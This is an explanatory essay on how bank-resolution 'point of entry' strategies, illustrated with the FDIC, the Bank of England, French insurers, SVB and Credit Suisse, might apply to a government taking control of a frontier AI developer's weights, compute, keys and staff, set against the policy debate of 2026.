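# Single and multiple points of entry in a state takeover of an AI developer

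## What a point of entry is and what it takes to control an AI model

A point of entry is the company a public authority applies its powers to when it takes over a business made up of several companies. The term comes from bank regulation. Since the financial crisis of 2007–08, authorities in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have planned how they would take over a large failing bank, which includes deciding which company or companies they would seize. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models, also belong to groups of companies linked by shares, board seats and contracts. A government that wanted to control one of their models would have to make the same choice.

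### Why the choice of company matters

A corporate group consists of a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls, usually by owning most or all of their shares. Although customers see one business with one name, each company in the group is a separate legal person that owns its own property, signs its own contracts, employs its own people and owes its own debts. The House of Lords settled this principle for English law in 1897, when it ruled that a bootmaker named Salomon did not owe his company's debts, even though he held all but six of its 20,007 shares. The United States Supreme Court applied the principle to groups in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, holding that owning a subsidiary does not by itself make the parent liable for the subsidiary's pollution.

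The legal separation between companies in a group limits government orders as it limits debts. Suppose company P owns company S, and S holds the files of an AI model and employs the engineers who run it. A government orders P to hand over the model. P doesn't have the files, but it can use its votes to elect new directors at S, who can then instruct S's staff. If P owns every share and both companies are in one country, this might take an afternoon, and a court may well punish P for refusing to use its votes. But outside investors may have the right to appoint some of S's directors, S may be a foreign company, or S may have promised another firm access to the model by contract. In any of these cases, an order to P gives the government less control than the organisation chart would lead it to expect. An order to S, in turn, does not bind P or a sister company that keeps a second copy of the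 model. The government can name all of these companies in one order, but it is then using several points of entry.

### Resolution and its two strategies

Resolution is the takeover and reorganisation of a failing bank by a public authority under special law, outside ordinary bankruptcy. *Planning to fail* (Smith, 2026) describes the Bank of England's aim in resolution as managing the failure without endangering financial stability or public money. Britain had no such regime before the financial crisis, and its government felt it had no choice but to bail banks out. The Banking Act 2009 created resolution powers and set some limits on them. The Bank of England must find that the strategy it picks is necessary in the public interest, and creditors who lose more than they would have in an insolvency can claim compensation.

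Under a single-point-of-entry strategy, the authority applies its powers to one company, usually the holding company that owns the others. The operating companies below it stay open, pay their staff and serve their customers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which takes over failed American banks, plans to handle the largest ones this way. As Wilmarth explains in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, only the parent would go into receivership, in which a public receiver replaces the board and management, and the FDIC would fund the subsidiaries to keep them running.

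Under a multiple-points-of-entry strategy, authorities apply their powers separately to two or more companies in the group. The approach suits a group of fairly self-sufficient national businesses. Each country's authority deals with the company on its own territory, and the group may break up as a result.

The comparison with AI has one large limit, which is that a bank authority chooses its entry point by asking where losses can fall, whereas a government taking over an AI developer would need to ask who controls the model. Smith writes that the Bank of England, in setting a firm's strategy, must keep in mind where the cost of recapitalising it should fall. Control of an AI model could lie with a subsidiary, a body that appoints directors, or a cloud company outside the group. Resolution also starts when a bank fails, whereas a government could decide to take charge of an AI developer's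 model while the developer is rich. Anthropic, for example, made its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

### The parts of control

Running a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI systems can do, requires several things that different companies may hold.

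The most important part of an AI model to control is its weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) calls them a valuable file of numbers that holds the key to the model's capabilities. Controlling them is difficult mostly because a file can be copied, so a state that seizes a server with the weights on it may not have the only copy. Others may be in the data centres that serve customers, in backups, and in the storage of business partners who host the model, alongside earlier versions from before the developer added its safeguards. Thieves may also have a copy. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has.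 A leaked copy can't be recalled, and the proposal for supervising AI laboratories in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists weights as the point at which the analogy with product recalls fails.

Someone who has only a model's weights can run the model. To fix its behaviour or train its successor, they also need the training code, the data and the records of what the developer tried. Running a model for millions of users takes separate software that spreads the work over thousands of chips.

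Controlling a model also takes computing power. Frontier models need specialised chips in large data centres, and developers rent many of these from cloud partners. The weights can't run without the chips, so the owner of a data centre can stop a model from running at that site without owning any of the model. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that cloud providers use this leverage by making supervision a condition of compute.

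Access keys are the passwords, encryption keys and administrator accounts that determine who can read, copy or change the weights. Someone who holds them can lock out everybody else, including the legal owner. Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models train and run only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This protects against theft, and it probably also reduces the number of people a government could work through if the company refused to cooperate.

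The staff know which of the code's quirks matter, and they can resign. A government can replace a company's directors by decree, but in most countries it would struggle to make engineers stay.

The last part is intellectual property and licences, which determine who has the right to use a model, not who is able to. A partner with a licence and a copy can lawfully keep running the model after its developer changes hands, if the contract allows it. A partner with a licence but no copy can't run the model itself, though it can sue to enforce the licence.

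The number of these parts a government needs depends on its goal. To stop a model, it needs the keys or the chips at every site where a copy runs. To run the model itself or have it improved, it needs nearly everything on the list, including the goodwill of people it cannot conscript.

### Three ways for a state to gain control

One way to take control of a model is to replace the developer's board. Directors appoint the chief executive and can have the company do anything it may lawfully do, such as copy the weights to a government server or end a training run. Whoever appoints most of the directors therefore indirectly controls everything the company owns and everything it can demand from others by contract. A bank receiver gets this control immediately, because the statute puts the receiver in the board's place. Without such a statute, a government would have to buy voting shares, win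 over the people who already hold the appointing rights, or pass a law. The company would still be bound by its contracts, so replacing the board would not in itself end a cloud partner's right to host the model.

A direct order tells a named company to do something or to stop, and leaves its owners and directors in place. For example, on 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US Commerce Department had sent it a letter with an export-control directive. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the directive told the company to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States. Such orders work well for prohibiting things but poorly for running a company, since the existing managers must do the work and can delay it in many ways. They also bind only the companies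 they are addressed to. Whether a cloud partner with its own copy of a model has to obey depends on the law behind the order and on whether the authority also wrote to the partner.

Physical control means that officials take the servers, cut off the data centres or make the operators hand over the keys. It does not require the board's cooperation, which makes it the natural choice in an emergency. However, it works only on copies of the model that officials can find and reach, and they cannot use an encrypted copy without its key.

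A government would probably combine the three, for instance by ordering the cloud companies to isolate their copies while it changed the developer's directors. If one board could command every copy, entering at that board would be enough, much as with a bank's holding company. The government would have to enter another company for each copy or right outside that board's command.

### The dispute over state power in late 2026

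The June letter made these questions practical. Within days, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) judged that the United States now had the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model. By August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases without specifying its criteria. So the government was already intervening while people disagreed about what powers it should have and under what rules.

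Developers have asked for some of this themselves, to different degrees. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Its plan would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate frontier models before release. But the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that marked up the text clause by clause. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

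Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- developers would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- government bodies, or third parties they license, would test and audit;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's;
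- a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, would have to pass before a much stronger model could help to improve the next one;
- safety standards would rise with a model's capabilities.

The second and fifth of these contain the provisions on government power. According to Mynavi News, the authorities could follow a defined procedure to block the release of a model that posed a risk society could not accept, as well as its training and use inside the company. They could also halt the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

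The reach into internal work is new. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had already told Axios in June that unreleased models carry risks, because people inside the company could misuse them or the models could leak to adversaries. Covering internal work also makes it harder to choose which company to address. For a public release, the obvious choice is the firm that sells the product. Internal training happens at whichever company employs the researchers and controls the computing cluster, which may not be the firm whose name customers know.

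Still, Amodei is asking for a veto. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and his five principles would not change who owns a developer or appoints its directors. Some critics doubt that even the veto would work. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes mandatory tests and audits but sees no sign yet that they would be backed by real enforcement. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill for one. A ban would be harder to enforce than a veto, because it would have to hold against anyone with enough chips and a copy of the weights, and the regulator might not know who most of them are.

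Adam Thierer makes the opposite criticism in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and a "soft" form made up of equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop, and that competition would stagnate. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument is strong against ownership, since a state with shares takes part in commercial decisions year after year, but weaker against a power that goes unused until a defined danger appears.

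Narrow powers can also be abused. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, favours a strong public coordinator for AI safety but warns that it could force laboratories to cooperate with intelligence services, demand backdoors, or punish firms that had lost political favour. He suggests judicial review, limits on how officials may use the data they collect, and sunset clauses that require the legislature to renew the powers. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the pressure towards state control to persist whatever the merits, because states have long absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, including tanks and missiles.

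It is unclear whether new AI laws will come soon. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto. He sees signs of support in both parties for "kill switches" and expects a shocking incident to shift opinion quickly, so he urges people to draft good laws beforehand. If he is right, officials could gain sweeping powers within weeks and would need to know immediately which companies to use them on.

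### Borrowing from bank regulation

Several proposals already borrow from finance, and Mehta's is the closest to resolution. He takes six mechanisms from Basel III, the international rules that followed the 2008 crisis, and finds an AI counterpart for each. The most dangerous developers would become "systemically important" institutions with stricter duties, as the largest banks do. The counterpart of the "living will", a bank's own plan for its orderly failure, is a plan for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency. Drawing up this plan would expose hidden dependencies before a crisis did. Mehta notes that Anthropic's earlier safety policies contained commitments to pause, and that the company's 2026 rewrite replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports. He thinks this strengthens the case for something like a formal resolution plan.

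He acknowledges the analogy's limits. Capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor could check, and no market continuously reprices a laboratory's risk. AI advances in weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles take years. Above all, once a dangerous model has spread, there is no equivalent to a central bank flooding the system with money. His plan designates laboratories and scores models but does not identify which legal entity an official would enter.

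Other ideas borrowed from financial regulation are further from a takeover. Lawfare describes several proposals from June and July 2026 modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers. One came from Google and another from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a third, under which the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A body of this type sets standards and supervises its members, so it doesn't need to decide whose board to replace. Applying the point-of-entry distinction to AI developers is therefore an extrapolation from bank practice, and it has to be tested against the structures of particular companies. Four questions cover most of that test.

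1. Who appoints the board of the company that runs the model? The answer shows whether a government could take command by acquiring one set of appointing rights, and whether those rights belong to shareholders at all.
2. Which company holds the weights and employs the staff? If this is not the company at the top, an order to the top has to travel down through votes and contracts before anything happens to the model.
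3. Who outside the group has copies or rights? A cloud partner may host the weights, hold a licence, or both, and a new board at the developer cannot simply tell such a partner what to do.
4. Which authority can reach each of them? For banks, much of this is settled in advance. Smith reports that when Credit Suisse was close to failure, the Bank of England could have given legal force in Britain to measures that the Swiss authorities took. AI developers and their partners work across borders without a comparable arrangement, and *Who Can Say No?* identifies borders as the place where the comparison with bank supervisors gives way: a laboratory facing a stop could restructure or move the work to a jurisdiction beyond the supervisor's reach.

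## How single and multiple entry work in banks

When large banks began to fail in 2007, American officials could not choose which company in a banking group to take over. The FDIC could put an insured bank into receivership, but it had no power over the bank's holding company or the group's other businesses. Britain had no resolution regime and relied on ordinary insolvency law. The largest banks each ran as a single business, although they consisted of hundreds or thousands of companies that shared money, computers and staff across borders.

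When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, its units entered separate insolvency proceedings, payments between them stopped, and its global accounting system shut down. *E Pluribus Unum*, a Money and Banking commentary on the two resolution strategies, reports the bankruptcy estate manager's recollection that for 90 days his team did not know whom the estate owed money or which assets it owned. Governments rescued many of the other large firms in trouble. The British government alone put in £137 billion, according to the Bank of England (2023).

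### Origins of the two strategies

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Title I requires the largest groups to write living wills that explain how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy. Title II allows the FDIC to become receiver of the holding company itself when bankruptcy would seriously harm the financial system. The Act requires shareholders and creditors to bear the losses but lets the FDIC choose the method.

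The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, published draft guidance in November 2012 that sorted the possible methods into single and multiple points of entry. Its definitions depend on who acts as well as where they act. Single entry involves one national authority, while multiple entry involves two or more that coordinate. The Board's final guidance of July 2013 kept both strategies.

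A month after the draft, *Resolving Globally Active, Systemically Important, Financial Institutions* (2012), by the American FDIC and the Bank of England, explained when each strategy fits. Single entry may be the simplest choice if the company at the top has issued enough debt to absorb the whole group's losses. If it has not, multiple entry suits the group better, particularly where its parts can continue on their own.

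The Bank of England also had a practical reason to prefer entry at the top. Its existing powers let it move a failed bank's business to a buyer or a temporary company. But in large British groups, the companies that owed the debts often also did the essential work, and each might have several thousand customers, counterparties and contracts. The two authorities thought it almost impossible to take such a company apart over a weekend without destroying value. Cancelling debts at the top would avoid this problem, but Britain did not yet have the legal power to do it and was waiting for European legislation.

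The FDIC published a fuller description of single entry in the Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal, and asked for comments. Its board had approved the text unanimously, although several members expressed serious reservations, according to *Single Point of Entry Resolution Implementation* (2013), a summary by the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics. In its *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), the FDIC still expects to use single entry if it becomes receiver of one of the largest American banks. The Bank of England considers single entry appropriate for most of the world's systemically important banks, because they are run centrally. It considers multiple entry appropriate for a few whose foreign subsidiaries have their own management and funding. The Bank of England can still depart from its plan when a bank fails.

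### Single entry step by step

Long before any failure, the holding company sells shares and bonds to outside investors and uses the money to buy shares and bonds that its subsidiaries issue only to it. Money and Banking puts the international requirement for this outside funding at 16 to 20 per cent of the largest banks' risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans and securities more heavily. American rules also require the holding company to be "clean", meaning free of obligations that would complicate converting its bonds into shares. Such a company owns little besides its stakes in the subsidiaries.

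When a subsidiary makes a large loss on bad loans, the loss first reduces the value of its shares, all of which the parent owns. If the shares can't absorb the whole loss, the authorities can write off bonds the subsidiary owes the parent. Each pound they write off moves a pound of the loss from the subsidiary to the parent. The subsidiary's depositors and trading partners lose nothing, because their claims rank ahead of the parent's. If the loss is large enough, the parent can no longer cover its own debts and fails, while the subsidiary stays open.

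In the United States, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must then recommend a Title II receivership. Other agencies replace the FDIC at this stage if the group is mainly a securities broker or an insurer. The Treasury secretary decides in consultation with the president. If the company's directors object, a court has 24 hours to review the case.

After becoming receiver, the FDIC sets up a new company, called a bridge financial company. It transfers the failed parent's assets to the bridge without needing anyone's consent. These are mainly the parent's shares in its subsidiaries and its loans to them. The FDIC leaves behind the parent's own shares, its subordinated debt (which ranks below ordinary debt) and most of its unsecured debt. The bridge takes on debts to essential suppliers so that the computers keep running. The FDIC picks the bridge's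 directors from candidates it has already screened, and they appoint a chief executive from the FDIC's nominees. The new management runs the business daily, but the FDIC can veto share issues, mergers, dividends and large asset sales, and can remove any director at will. Managers responsible for the failure must leave, but most employees keep their jobs.

The bridge can direct the subsidiaries because it owns their shares, which carry votes for their boards. The FDIC can therefore control hundreds of companies by transferring the assets of one. Without those votes, the bridge would own the subsidiaries but could not direct them. This matters for copying the method at an AI developer, because special share classes elect directors at OpenAI and Anthropic.

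The bridge should be able to borrow from private lenders, since it has the old parent's assets but few of its debts. If markets are closed, the FDIC can lend to it from the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which draws on the Treasury. The Act initially limits this borrowing to 10 per cent of the failed group's total assets. After a valuation and a repayment plan, the limit becomes 90 per cent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. If those assets fall short, other large financial companies must pay the difference.

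Independent experts then value the business so that the FDIC can work out who has lost what. The FDIC's 2013 notice gives the example of an invented group, ABC Universal Holdings, with losses of as much as $155 billion. The shareholders lose all of their $128 billion and the subordinated bondholders all of their $15 billion. The other bondholders, who had lent $120 billion, lose the remaining $12 billion. In exchange for the $108 billion they have left, they receive $100 billion in shares of the successor company, which makes them the group's owners, along with $3 billion in new subordinated debt and $5 billion in new ordinary debt. They also get options or similar rights that pay out if the experts have set the value too low.

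In 2013 the FDIC hoped to finish this exchange within six to nine months, but it now expects the whole process to take nine months or longer. Before the bridge closes, its managers must produce a plan to sell, shrink or split businesses until the successor could go through ordinary bankruptcy.

The British version can work without a bridge company because the parent survives and keeps its authorisation. The Bank of England would use a bail-in, a legal order that writes off or converts the parent's shares and bonds. A third party such as a depositary bank holds the shares on trust for some months while valuers work out the losses, and former creditors receive certificates that they can later exchange for shares. The Bank would probably appoint an administrator, who may control all the shares' voting rights until the new owners take over.

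Single and multiple entry both need protection against contracts that end when a company fails. British law prevents a bank's counterparties from cancelling contracts only because the bank has entered resolution, and the Bank of England can suspend termination rights for up to two business days. Without such rules, a supplier could cut off an essential service just as officials took over. A government that took over an AI developer under some other law would have to check the developer's computing contracts for the same risk, because a clause that lets a cloud partner leave on a change of control could leave the new management without chips.

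### Multiple entry and the banks that plan for it

Under multiple entry, the group divides itself beforehand into sections, usually along national borders. Each section has its own resolution entity, the company that local officials would enter, which sells outside investors as many of its own bonds as the local authority requires. If one section fails, its authority writes off that section's shares and turns its bonds into new shares, so the section leaves the group under new owners. The other sections keep operating. If several fail at once, the authority in the group's home country coordinates the response.

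HSBC, a British bank that earns much of its profit in Asia, has described three such sections in its annual reports, in Europe, Asia and the United States, each headed by a holding company. The foreign subsidiaries of the Spanish banks Santander and BBVA largely raise their own deposits and capital. Santander has large businesses in Britain, Brazil, Mexico and the United States, and BBVA in Mexico and Turkey. Under their multiple-entry plans, European authorities would deal with the Spanish parent and its section, while local authorities would deal with the main foreign sections. Authorities update resolution plans regularly, so these boundaries may change.

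Under multiple entry, the procedure within one section of a banking group can look exactly like single entry, so the whole process can amount to several single entries side by side. For example, the British holding company of a foreign group may issue bonds to investors and pass the money down to its operating companies. The Bank of England would enter at that holding company and keep the operating companies open.

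The approach only works if each section can operate alone, but many large banks keep customer records, trading systems, risk models and legal staff in one place for the whole group because it is cheaper to pay for them once. When the group breaks up, a solvent section that loses access to them may be unable to operate, which is close to what happened at Lehman. Money and Banking lists three remedies: each section can run the services itself, a separate service company inside the group can provide them, or the group can buy them from an outside supplier. Any of these may cost the group some of the savings that made it worth being global.

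AI developers are a harder case than most banks in this respect, because nearly every product depends on one trained model, and the same researchers and clusters produce its successor. A regional sales subsidiary without access to the weights would have nothing to sell its customers.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a group has 100 of loss-absorbing resources, 40 in shares and 60 in bonds. It has two subsidiaries of equal size, A and B. A loses 60 and B loses nothing.

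Under single entry, all 100 can absorb losses at either subsidiary. The shareholders lose their 40 and the bondholders lose 20 of their 60. The remaining 40 of bonds become shares, so the group has 40 in shares, the same amount as before the loss, and the former bondholders own it. The group has no loss-absorbing bonds left and will have to sell new ones before it is ready for another failure.

Under multiple entry each subsidiary has 50 of its own, 20 in shares and 30 in bonds. A's 50 is gone and another 10 of losses remains, which falls on A's other creditors, on the deposit insurer or on taxpayers. B still has its full 50, and A's authority cannot touch it. The outcome depends heavily on where the losses are:

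| Losses | One pool of 100 | Separate funds of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A loses 60, B nothing | No shortfall, 40 left | A is 10 short, B keeps 50 |
| A and B lose 30 each | No shortfall, 40 left | No shortfall, 20 left in each |
| A loses 110, B nothing | 10 short, nothing left for B | A is 60 short, B keeps 50 |

In the middle row the two strategies do equally well, because the losses fall evenly. Pooling helps when one subsidiary has large losses and the other doesn't. If either subsidiary might lose 60 but never both together, a pool of 60 would be enough, whereas separate funds would need 60 each. If both were likely to lose 60 in the same crisis, the group would need 120 under either strategy.

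The last row shows the case for separation. Committing the whole pool to A uses up B's protection and still fails to save A. An authority could abandon A and protect B, but that would mean changing strategy in the middle of the crisis.

A practical difficulty is that the parent has no cash left after investing 50 in each subsidiary, so A's missing 10 has to come out of B. If the parent had instead invested 35 in each and kept 30 in cash, it could send the 30 to A, which would end with 5 while B kept its 35. The total would still be 40, and B's regulator would not have to give anything up. However, regulators abroad may dislike that arrangement because they have to trust the parent to send the money when it is needed.

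### Why national regulators may refuse to share

The economists Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke modelled this problem in *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks*. The bank in their model has subsidiaries in two countries, and each national regulator looks after its own country. They conclude that single entry is the efficient choice, for the reason in the first row of the table, but that regulators will often be unwilling to carry it out.

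The unwillingness can arise before any crisis. Say A is a volatile trading business and B a stable savings bank. B's regulator can expect to send money far more often than it receives it, so it has little reason to agree to a common pool, even though the two countries together would gain from one. Agreement is easiest when each side thinks both are equally likely to need help.

It can also arise during the crisis, after both countries have signed. A has now lost 60, and B's regulator must allow at least 10 to leave. To make both subsidiaries equally strong, with 20 each, it would have to give up 30. Politicians and depositors in B's country will ask why, and any help in return would be years away. B's regulator will probably cooperate if the sum is small, or if B would suffer badly from losing the group's shared systems. If the sum is large, the regulator will be tempted to ring-fence the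 money by forbidding B to send it abroad.

Money and Banking describes a case in which a bank's home and foreign subsidiaries both fail and the home authority controls what remains at the parent. The foreign authority expects the home authority to favour the home subsidiary, so it writes down the foreign subsidiary's debts to the parent before it needs to. This imposes losses on the parent and may cause the failure that everybody feared. The commentary gives three conditions for preventing such a race: the subsidiaries must have issued enough loss-absorbing debt to the parent, the foreign subsidiary must have done so under its own country's law, and the two authorities must trust each other.

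Bolton and Oehmke find multiple entry better when the transfers needed in a crisis would be too large for regulators to honour. In that case the group will break up anyway. If everybody knows this beforehand, each subsidiary can hold its own resources, and the group can organise its computers and staff so that the parts would survive separately. If regulators try single entry and it fails, the group breaks into the same parts unprepared.

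The FDIC and Bank of England had been more hopeful in 2012. They argued that single entry leaves foreign subsidiaries open and broadly unaffected, so foreign officials would have little reason not to cooperate. This is plausible when the parent has ample money, and the authorities have since added joint exercises and regular meetings about individual banks. The argument is weakest when the parent's money runs out. British law itself lets the Bank of England refuse, with the Treasury's consent, to support a foreign authority's action that would harm financial stability in Britain or treat British depositors differently from depositors in the foreign authority's own country.

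Only part of this reasoning carries over to AI. Two governments that each hold a copy of a model's weights don't have to divide them, since one can run its copy without reducing the other's. They do have to divide chips, because a cluster that is busy for one government is not available to the other. If the two distrust each other, each may seize the copies and data centres within its reach before the other acts, much as the nervous bank regulator writes down its subsidiary's debts early.

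### Criticism of single entry

Wilmarth, a law professor, thinks that imposing losses on the parent's shareholders and bondholders will not supply enough money, so he expects more rescues at public expense. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the pool is too small. The FDIC answers that regulators now require the largest banks to issue a minimum amount of long-term debt, and that any money from the Orderly Liquidation Fund would be a secured loan, with the industry liable for what the failed bank can't repay. That addresses who pays in the end, but it is less convincing on the public's risk in the meantime. Federal Financial Analytics cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that Title II might cost taxpayers as much as $20 billion, which they would recover only over a long period.

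The authorities have never treated single entry as sufficient for every loss. In their joint paper, they accepted that British officials might have to enter one or more operating subsidiaries if the losses there were too great for the group to absorb or too uncertain to estimate. They saw Britain's ring-fence, the rule that separates a group's retail bank from its riskier businesses, as an advantage in such cases because officials could separate the retail bank from the group intact.

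Paul Kupiec and Peter Wallison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a plan to rescue a failing insured bank through its parent could conflict with an older statute. That statute sets out how the FDIC deals with a failed insured bank, with losses falling on the bank's creditors and the deposit insurance fund. A related difficulty is that Title II applies only to a company that is itself in default or in danger of it, and a parent can lose its whole investment in a subsidiary and remain solvent. If the group in the example had 80 in shares and only 20 in bonds, the parent would lose 50 when A failed and still own 50 against debts of 20. A would be insolvent, but the parent would not have failed, so the FDIC could not take it over under Title II.

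One reply is to make sure that the parent owes enough. In the original example it has 60 in bonds, so it fails if it loses 50 because it can't pay them. The long-term debt requirement therefore provides money and makes it more likely that a large loss in a subsidiary gives the FDIC legal grounds to take over the parent. This probably answers the point about default for the largest losses, but it does not settle the conflict with the older statute.

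Wilmarth and Stephen Lubben, another law professor, have also argued together that single entry shields the big financial firms that trade with a bank's subsidiaries, while losses fall on the parent's bondholders, who include ordinary savers with money in mutual funds and pensions. Federal Financial Analytics noted in 2013 that such firms might move their contracts from the parent to the subsidiaries to get this protection. If they face no risk there, they will lend cheaply and with little scrutiny, and large banks will keep an advantage over small ones.

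The FDIC replied that it could still put the worst subsidiaries into receivership, which would impose losses on their uninsured depositors and other unsecured creditors. But it did not clearly commit to doing so, and it has reason to hesitate. Single entry keeps customers calm by assuring them that the subsidiaries are safe, and a credible threat to close some subsidiaries would give those customers a reason to run. The assurance may not work anyway, because depositors may not be able to tell a single-entry bank from a multiple-entry one in a panic. Federal Financial Analytics (2024) pointed out that the FDIC's newer paper does not address whether they could.

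Evidence could settle some of this, but there is very little. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, conceded in April 2024 that "we have yet to execute an orderly resolution of a U.S. GSIB", one of the largest and most connected banks. He added that questions would remain until the agency did so successfully. The bank failures of 2023 did not provide that test.

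### Entering at the top or at the operating company

Choosing between single and multiple entry doesn't settle the level at which officials enter a group inside their own country. *Points of entry into resolution in the insurance sector* (2025), published by the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes entry at the top company, or "topco", from entry at an operating company, or "opco". A topco heads a group or its national section, and it may be a pure holding company or a business in its own right. An opco is an individual company that does the work, such as writing policies and paying claims.

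With entry at the top, the action officials take there must be enough to fix the whole group. The group's companies must already have contracts that pass losses between them, such as guarantees from the parent to its subsidiaries or extensive reinsurance within the group. Entry at operating companies suits a group whose members manage and fund themselves. Officials use their powers only on companies that perform critical functions, or whose failure would endanger those functions or another aim of resolution.

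French insurance groups mostly fall into the second category. The law generally separates life insurance from other kinds, so a group that sells both needs at least two companies. Legal expenses insurance is usually in another company, because the group's other insurers could have a conflict of interest in handling the claims. Mergers have left some groups with members under different legal codes. A critical function may therefore be spread over several companies, and the ACPR would have to enter each of them to preserve it. Unlike banks, insurers also have no minimum requirement for loss-absorbing debt, which removes much of the reason for entering at the top company. The ACPR concludes that large French groups generally need multiple entry across borders and entry at operating companies at home.

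It allows exceptions. An insurer that performs no critical function might still be so large that its collapse would threaten financial stability, which could justify acting at the head of the group. Acting there may also be better when officials want to preserve most of a group and have suitable tools, which a new European directive on failing insurers will give them.

The number of entries and their level are separate decisions, so a government could use one point of entry at the bottom of an AI developer's group, by taking over the operating company that holds the weights and employs the engineers. Its order would reach the model in fewer steps than if it started with a parent company, and it might avoid the special rights of a foundation or foreign owner higher up. But the parent would still own the shares, and could try to put its own directors back unless the government also suspended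 the parent's votes. The order also would not cover sister companies with copies of the model.

Support services can also affect the choice between single and multiple entry. Some French groups have placed shared services such as computing in a jointly owned body that is not an insurer, so officials who entered only the insurers could miss the body those insurers depend on. The ACPR therefore wants every such service mapped in advance, including which company provides it, which receives it, what it costs, how quickly the insurer could replace it, and whether the contract permits termination in a resolution. If a contract would obstruct a resolution, the ACPR can require the insurer to remove the obstacle before any crisis. For an AI developer, the map would start with the companies that supply its chips and host its weights.

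## The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in 2023

In March 2023 two banking groups failed nine days apart, and the authorities did not use single entry for either. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California, the FDIC took over the company that held the deposits but not its parent. At Credit Suisse, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA had prepared the documents to take over the top company, but the government backed a merger with UBS instead.

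### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. On Wednesday 8 March it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of about $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion, together nearly three-quarters of the bank's deposits. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), the run left no time to look for a buyer. California's bank regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

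American law largely determined where the FDIC entered. For a single point of entry, the FDIC would have used Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which does not apply to insured banks, so it would have had to enter at the parent, SVB Financial Group. The parent owed only about $3.3 billion on its bonds. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) puts the cost of the failure to the deposit insurance fund at about $20 billion, so the bondholders could have covered only a fraction of it. SVB was below the size at which American rules require loss-absorbing debt.

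At first the FDIC protected only insured deposits, and over 90 per cent of SVB's were uninsured. It offered uninsured depositors a part payment within a week and a certificate for the rest. On Sunday 12 March, with runs starting at other banks, the Treasury secretary approved a systemic risk exception, which let the FDIC protect every depositor. The FDIC moved the business into a bridge bank, appointed new directors and managers, and sold the deposits and loans to First Citizens Bank two weeks later. SVB's shareholders lost their investment, and a special levy on other banks pays for protecting the uninsured deposits.

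The British subsidiary, SVB UK, had its own run on the Friday and lost about 30 per cent of its deposits in five or six hours. It had been a branch of the Californian bank until 2022, when British supervisory policy and its own growth led it to become a separate company. Because it now had shares, which a branch does not, the Bank of England could sell it under British law without waiting for the FDIC to dispose of its parent.

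The Bank of England planned to let SVB UK go into insolvency because the subsidiary performed no function critical to the British financial system, and it announced this on the evening of Friday 10 March. But SVB UK's customers were concentrated in the technology sector, and officials wanted them to keep access to their accounts, so they prepared a sale in parallel. When SVB UK failed to find a buyer by itself, the Bank used its resolution powers to transfer all the subsidiary's shares to HSBC for £1 on Monday 13 March.

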